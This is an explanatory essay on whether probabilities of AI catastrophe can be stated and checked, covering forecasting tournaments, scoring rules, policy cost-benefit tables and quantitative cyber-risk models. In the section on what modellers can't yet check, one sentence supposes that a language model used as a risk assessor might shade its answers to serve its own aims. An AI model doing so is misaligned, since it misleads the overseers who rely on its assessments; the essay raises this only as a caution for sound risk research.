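Companies may also be vague out of self-interest, to limit their legal liability. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" is easier to defend legally than one to keep them below 1 in 10,000.

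A measurable warning sign avoids some of these problems. The August report includes a test of how many of Anthropic's past research problems a model can diagnose. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The 85% threshold is the kind of prediction that METR found lacking in February, though it isn't a probability of anything going wrong, and Anthropic could have set it in the wrong place. A score of 90% would oblige Anthropic either to treat the model as more dangerous or to explain why the threshold was wrong. The blogger expects that companies will sometimes revise a threshold after a model that seems harmless crosses it.

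## Can a stated probability of AI catastrophe be checked?

Defenders of the implicit-probability argument would tell Anthropic to replace "very low" with a number others could check. Many people have already published numbers for the worst outcome, human extinction caused by AI, so we can examine how well those numbers can be checked.

The best-known figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as reported by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

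| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much, even though participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading each other. Stating probabilities made the disagreement plain but did not help the participants resolve it.

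### Nothing to derive the number from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count events in a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate may vary by 20% or so with the choice of data, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

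The second way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AI would need to match a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't give the chance of losing control of AI.

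Extrapolation can fail even when there is plenty of data. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, takes a trend that researchers found in over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of such an attack over 50 years. But the trend holds over three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the chance would be at least 1,000 times lower.

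That leaves the third way, offering a personal judgement and asking people to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their objection is narrower than Stark's, because they largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability. They also don't object to companies using these forecasts privately. But they argue that a government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public more of an explanation than a forecaster's estimate of, say, 3%.

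Defenders of forecasting reply that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge how likely it is. This seems right, and it shows that the lack of a reference class is no reason to stop thinking about likelihood, though the reply doesn't make anyone's figure reliable. A government might reasonably use a rough estimate to decide which danger to study first and still want better evidence before banning something.

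### From fears to numbers and back

Even a well-founded probability is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

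The story also supports the other side. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed how differently she used the word. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves needed a number to explain what was wrong. They wrote that 15% was about a thousand times too high for what they would call techno-optimism, which puts their own limit at about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. Khan's stated probability let other people check what she meant by "optimist", but not whether 15% was a sensible estimate.

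The critics have stronger evidence in a survey that titotal quotes from the tournament report. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

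These people probably did not have an implicit probability that the survey uncovered. Some of them may have had a vague sense that extinction was possible but unlikely, and expressed it in whatever numbers seemed to suit the question. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting under the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect thousands of times weaker could still matter. For example, a change of wording that cut the experts' median by a factor of 100 would lower it from 3% to 0.03%.

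### Two forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event whose true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F has the better score.

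Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.2%, and F gives it 0.2% while G gives it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is 0.002 and G's is 0.010. If it does, F's is 6.2 and G's is 4.6. On average, F's penalty is slightly lower. Across all events with a probability below 1%, her average advantage is about 0.0025 per event. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so her advantage across all events is about 0.000025 per event.

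Each forecaster's score depends mainly on which events happen, so luck easily hides such a small difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that telling F from G would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. They leave out constant factors, and including these raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion.

But the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts for everything above 1% and get identical scores, so the luck on those questions cancels out. Only the events below 1% matter. For those, the average gap is about 0.0025 and the variance of the gap also happens to be about 0.0025. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average gap is 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of events needed is roughly

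1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100.

The improbable events make up 1% of all the events, so the total number of questions needed is about 110,000. The same method reduces the number needed for the Brier score from a trillion to about 80,000. An organiser who already knew which events were improbable could ask only about those, which would take about a thousand questions.

Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable".

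Forecasters of similar skill can still be hard to rank, even when they answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

Testing a forecaster on a thousand questions helps little with extinction, because the questions would have to be about other things. She might do very well on volcanic eruptions, plane crashes and bank failures, and so show that she handles small probabilities sensibly, but we would still have to assume that her skill carries over to AI. This is the reference-class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event. A similar question arises for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on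 ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question.

The outcome itself can't settle which forecast was better either. If humanity doesn't survive to 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does, the experts' median forecast gave that outcome a probability of 97%, and the superforecasters' median gave it 99.62%. The second is only 1.03 times the first, so survival would be only weak evidence in favour of the superforecasters.

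Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. They correct this in a footnote, since a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean. The mean can look surprisingly high without being an exaggeration. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%.

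### Substitutes for an outcome

Some of the tournament's organisers knew about these difficulties before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant future are hard to find.

When there is no outcome to score forecasts against, people can instead be rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts. In the tournament, those who were best at this gave lower probabilities of extinction. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried others were. This is a reason to doubt how well they understood their opponents, but a person can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the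 published medians now make other people's forecasts easy to predict. A forecaster in the next tournament could score well by staying close to 0.38%, without learning anything about the risk.

Combining many forecasts helps only if their errors differ. On the tournament's short-term questions, the participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that some experts' errors are so extreme that the average may never stabilize, however many forecasts are added. A median is less sensitive to extreme forecasts than an average, but it can't correct a bias that most of the participants share.

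Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its safety or take up forecasting. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. This somewhat supports the suspicion about the experts, though people may also have joined the movement because they found the arguments about AI convincing.

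### What the results show so far

By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. AI progressed much faster than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

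| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Narayanan and Kapoor had advised that anyone who trusted these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The results weaken that advice, at least for questions about how fast AI will improve. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the results don't show that forecasters underestimate technology in general.

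In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

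Todd counts his own forecasts among the misses. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He found two specific mistakes in his reasoning, including giving too little weight to a recent acceleration, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. Defenders of explicit numbers promise this kind of accountability. If Todd had written only that progress would be "fast", he might never have noticed the mistakes.

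Even if superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, they may have underestimated the risk of extinction only slightly. Their estimate depends both on whether very powerful AI arrives by 2100 and on how likely it is to cause extinction if it does. Suppose a superforecaster gave 76% to the first and 0.5% to the second, for a total of 0.38%. If progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain to arrive, her total rises only to 0.5%. If she had started with 38% and 1% instead, it would rise to 1%, still a third of the experts' median.

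Faster progress could also raise the second number, for example by leaving less time to make AI safe. This is reasonable, but the benchmark results don't test it. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Extinction would also be an effect on the world, so someone who misjudged test scores but judged the economic effects correctly has a mixed record on the relevant questions.

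The Institute looked for a connection between short-term accuracy and views on existential risk by dividing the participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their estimates for 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. So far, a person's short-term record is of very little help in judging her estimate of extinction risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

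### Checking the reasoning

People can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about extinction. A forecaster who takes part commits in advance to what she would conclude from each answer.

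Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, and says that if this happened she would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the last two figures gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that such an attack happens and extinction follows. Her overall estimate should be at least that high, but it is ten times lower. A colleague who knows nothing about AI can therefore show that at least one of her three numbers is wrong.

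She might fix the inconsistency by raising her estimate to 1 in 100,000 or by deciding that the attack would worry her less. Either way, her colleagues would learn more about her views than they could from "very unlikely". But consistent estimates can still all be far too high or far too low.

Defenders of forecasting say that changes in a person's estimate are also informative. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and commits to raising that figure if the power grid fails. If the grid then fails and she keeps the same figure, she has broken her commitment, and others can ask her why. This is probably the most useful way to hold someone to account for a forecast about 2100 before 2100. However, it requires her to have said in advance what would change her estimate, and most published estimates of extinction risk come without such commitments.

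### Does opposing restrictions assume a low risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject policies that restrict AI development. The implicit-probability argument seems to apply to them too, because rejecting a precaution usually makes sense only if the risk is below the break-even point. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $2 trillion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 quadrillion. Rejecting the pause would then minimise expected loss only if the chance of the catastrophe was below 0.4%. The superforecasters' median for extinction is just below that and the experts' is far above it, so by rejecting the pause the critics would be siding with the superforecasters, even though they advised everyone not to take either figure too seriously.

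Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion if a pause wouldn't work. They say restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk. If that is true, rejecting restrictions makes sense however high the risk is, and their position depends on the direction of an effect rather than the size of a probability. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions when they thought forecasts about AI were so unreliable. We can sometimes judge a direction without a number. For example, we know that locking the fire exits makes a building more dangerous, even if we don't know the chance of a fire. But the effect of restricting AI is much more disputed.

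They also place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom, so their choice is weaker evidence of what they believe. A jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty because the law requires more than probable guilt. We can't infer from the verdict how likely the jury thought her guilt was unless we know the standard of proof. Still, someone has to set that standard by weighing the harm of wrongful convictions against that of wrongful acquittals. A standard that suits criminal trials might be too demanding when wrongly rejecting a restriction could lead to extinction.

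The critics propose that governments choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A hypothetical programme of better cybersecurity and disease surveillance would cost $50 billion, bring $60 billion in ordinary benefits and also cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. The table compares its net benefit with that of the pause.

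| Chance of catastrophe | Security programme | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +$11 billion | −$1,995 billion |
| 0.38% | +$390 billion | −$100 billion |
| 3% | +$3,010 billion | +$13,000 billion |

The programme is worth having in every row of the table, so a government can adopt it without deciding which forecasters to believe. Sensible policy therefore doesn't always need a probability. But at 3% the pause would do more than four times as much good as the programme, and the government could do both. Whether to add the pause still depends on the probability, unless the critics are right that it would backfire.

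Published estimates may also be the wrong ones to put in such a table. Another reader of the essay observed that if we expect people to deflect an asteroid, the chance of it killing everyone might be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a superforecaster may give 0.38% partly because she expects governments to restrict dangerous AI. Her figure would then be no evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary. To calculate the benefit of a pause, a government needs the probability of catastrophe without one, but forecasters who give a single number rarely say what they assumed.

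The critics still prefer policies that don't depend on a particular estimate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience to harm, with making AI systems behave as intended as only one part. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan an early warning system that regularly tests whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. A government could prepare restrictions now and impose them if later papers passed, but it would first have to decide how dangerous a passing result would be.

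## What does a quantitative model of AI risk add to a rating?

To decide how much danger a test result indicates, a government needs an account of how an AI system that passed the test could lead to harm. A quantitative risk model is an attempt to provide one by splitting a danger into parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, then estimating each part and combining the estimates. Someone who doubts the total can look for the part that is wrong, which isn't possible when the only figure given is a 3% chance of human extinction.

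### From a test score to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit, set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it on cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios. The kinds of attacker, target and attack on their lists can combine in 560 ways, so they keep a few that are realistic and that AI could make worse.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability splits further, into the steps that an attacker must complete.
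3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the values in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Past incidents provide some of the evidence.
4. Choose an indicator of what AI can do, usually a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), and put its tasks in order of difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably do. They answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again. Each answer includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between them.
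6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions give a spread of possible yearly losses.

Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI brings the number of attackers to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $22.5 million. A critic who doubts that AI will attract new attackers can keep the number at 100 and get $15 million, so the two sides know how much of their disagreement depends on that assumption.

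The simulation matters because multiplying everyone's best guesses can give a result that is much too low. For numbers of attackers and sums of money, the researchers fit a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If the best guess is 20, the lowest value 10 and the highest 150, the average is 40, twice the best guess. With three independent quantities like that, the product of the best guesses would be an eighth of the true average.

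Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to prove wrong than a numerical one. If a model implies a tenfold increase but yearly damage stays flat, the model needs review.

The researchers also ran a small test of their review process. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons, after falsifying three of them (50% to 85%, 70% to 90%, and 90% to 25%) and rewriting the reasons to match. The expert knew that some values might be false, but not which, and he disputed all three false ones. The three original figures multiply to 32%, and the false ones to 19%. Because the errors partly cancelled out, a reviewer who saw only the product would have had much less to object to.

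This is encouraging, but the result comes from one reviewer who had been warned, and his only objection to one false estimate was that it felt "a little high". We would also need to know how many of the nine genuine estimates he disputed, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every false estimate.

### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected yearly loss above the baseline. The increase came mostly from a larger number of attacks in some scenarios, and mostly from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

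Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts were asked to estimate the model's ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

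On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of theirs. Two quantities that are each 70% lower are enough to produce a gap that large, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, although it had been told that the system could do all the easier tasks too.

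Some of the human answers were odd as well. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers could spot these slips because they had asked about each part separately.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The explanation the language model generated was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The language model's ranges with AI were also often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline ranges from 10 to 150 attackers with a best guess of 20, and the estimate with AI ranges from 15 to 35 with a best guess of 25. The average falls from 40 to 25. A reader who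 knew only that the experts thought AI made espionage "less likely" could not have known that part of the reduction came from narrower ranges.

### Four unlikely steps

Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps, and an assessor rates each one "unlikely", meaning a 10% chance. The chance that the attacker completes all four depends on how the steps are related.

| Relation between the steps | Chance of completing all four |
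|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Each later step has a 50% chance once the one before succeeds | 1.25% |
| One attacker in ten is skilled | 6.6% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% |

In the row about skill, a skilled attacker has a 90% chance of completing each step, and other attackers have about a 1% chance. An attacker picked at random still has a 10% chance at each step. But anyone who completes one step is probably skilled, so they are likely to complete the rest.

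If an assessor rates each of an attack's four steps "unlikely", a reader can't tell whether she thinks the whole attack has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Writing "10%" for each step would leave the same doubt. To remove it, she has to estimate how likely each step is once the attacker has completed the ones before it. Multiplying those estimates gives the chance of completing all four, whether or not the steps are independent. Murray and colleagues asked their cyber experts for estimates in this form.

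Their models leave out some other connections. For example, more people may attempt an attack if it becomes easier. Suppose there is an even chance of 100 attempts with a 1% success rate or 300 attempts with a 3% rate. The expected number of successes is 5, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average rate gives only 4.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the number of possible connections between parameters grows quickly. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But estimating every connection may not help, since the new estimates can be so uncertain that including them doesn't improve the model.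 This difficulty is a good reason to keep a model small.

### Levels with reasons attached

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses a method that falls between verbal ratings and exact numbers. The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers estimate the chance of a disaster from the sequence of failures that would lead to it. Assessors give each scenario one of six levels of harm and a level of likelihood, each of which stands for a stated range of odds. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls this kind of scheme semi-quantitative and gives the UK's National Risk Register as an example.

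Defined levels avoid false precision without leaving readers to guess what "very low" means. They are less suitable when someone will multiply the probabilities of several steps. If we know only that each of four steps has a 1% to 10% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing all four could be anything from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000.

The method also requires assessors to write down their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. For the four-step attack, an assessor could write "0.01%, assuming independent steps, but up to 10% if one skill is enough for all of them".

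When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against complacency, but any overestimates multiply from step to step. If the assessors choose a value three times too high at each of four steps, the result is 81 times too high. Such a figure could help people decide which dangers to study first, but it would be a poor guide to how much to spend on each.

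Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, along with the parts of society it could harm, and make a fairly rough estimate for each danger. The nine cyber scenarios are more detailed, but they leave out every attack that doesn't fit one of them, so adding up their risks would probably understate the total. A regulator who wants to know that the total is below some limit needs an upper bound, which a handful of scenarios can't provide.

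### What the modellers can't yet check

Jackson and colleagues favour quantification because regulators in Europe and California already ask AI developers to assess catastrophic risks but mostly don't specify how. They argue that without numbers, nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces a risk or enforce a limit consistently.

They acknowledge that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Language models are cheaper than human experts, but using them to judge the danger of language models is circular. A model with information about the assessment's purpose might even give answers that serve its own aims.

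Testing a finished model is harder still, since the catastrophes that matter most haven't happened. Modellers can try backtesting a model by checking whether it would have predicted past events. But estimates of the damage from past cyberattacks vary widely between sources, and incident records seldom show whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

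Testing one part at a time is more promising. Researchers can give some novices an AI system, have others work without one, and measure how many in each group complete a practice task. The results could show that an expert's estimate for one step was too high or too low, but they would be little help in estimating how many people want to attack anyone. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials before they take place.

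Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing several models of the same risk. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly loss but rank the same safeguard as best. Suppose safeguards A, B and C would save $50 million, $20 million and $5 million a year according to one model, and $5 million, $2 million and $0.5 million according to another. If the safeguards cost the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose A whichever model is right. But if A costs $10 million a year, it is worth buying only if the first model is right. Models that rely on the same experts or benchmarks may also produce similar results only because they share the same mistakes.

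### How much the structure does without numbers

Both the SaferAI researchers and Jackson and colleagues say that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers. Drawing the path from an AI system to a harm forces people to state their assumptions and can show which step has the least evidence. Others can then point out that two steps depend on the same skill, or that an attacker could bypass one of them. METR likewise found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning, even though Anthropic had given its ratings in words.

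Some conclusions follow from a model's structure alone. An attack that needs four steps can't be more likely than its least likely step, so if one step is almost impossible, the attack is too, and there is no need to estimate the other three. Adding a second route to the same harm cannot make that harm less likely.

We need numbers when some factors raise the risk and others lower it. If a safeguard makes one step of an attack harder but a new AI system makes another easier, we can't tell from the diagram whether the attack has become more or less likely overall. We also can't tell whether a shared skill raises the chance of success slightly or a thousandfold. So the structure probably exposes most of the assumptions, and the numbers show which of them matter.

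Participants in the workshop doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, and Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Touzet and colleagues examined five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them use firm guarantees against certain unacceptable failures as well as probabilities. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI, but developers don't understand how their systems work well enough to give many such guarantees.

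### Discipline or decoration

A figure adds discipline if new evidence would change it, a plausible change in it would change a decision, and an outsider could find a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Suppose the safety committee simply writes "1 in 10,000 a year" beside its rating of "low" for the chemical accident. Residents learn what the committee means by "low", which is useful, but they can't tell what evidence would change the figure or where it might be wrong.

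Suppose the committee reaches the same number from three parts. A valve fails one year in 100, the alarm misses one failure in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails in one in ten of the cases the alarm misses. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000 a year, which is below 1 in 5,000, so the flood defences come first. Then an inspector notices that the alarm and the shutdown share a power supply. If that means they always fail together, the probability is 1 in 1,000, and the chemical plant should come first.

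The main strength of the cyber models is that outsiders can find mistakes in them, as the odd result for espionage shows. They respond only partly to evidence. A new benchmark score changes the estimated loss at once, but experts supplied the link between scores and losses, and no score can show whether that link is right. Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact figures yet, though they think the models can help defenders decide what to protect first.

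A figure can meet all three conditions and still be wrong, for instance because the committee overlooked accidents that don't start with the valve. Splitting up an estimate also makes it easier to reach a convenient total. If an assessor lowers each of four independent steps from 10% to 6%, the total becomes almost eight times smaller, though no single change looks unreasonable. It helps if experts commit to their estimates of the parts before anyone calculates the total, and if they publish their first answers alongside their final ones.
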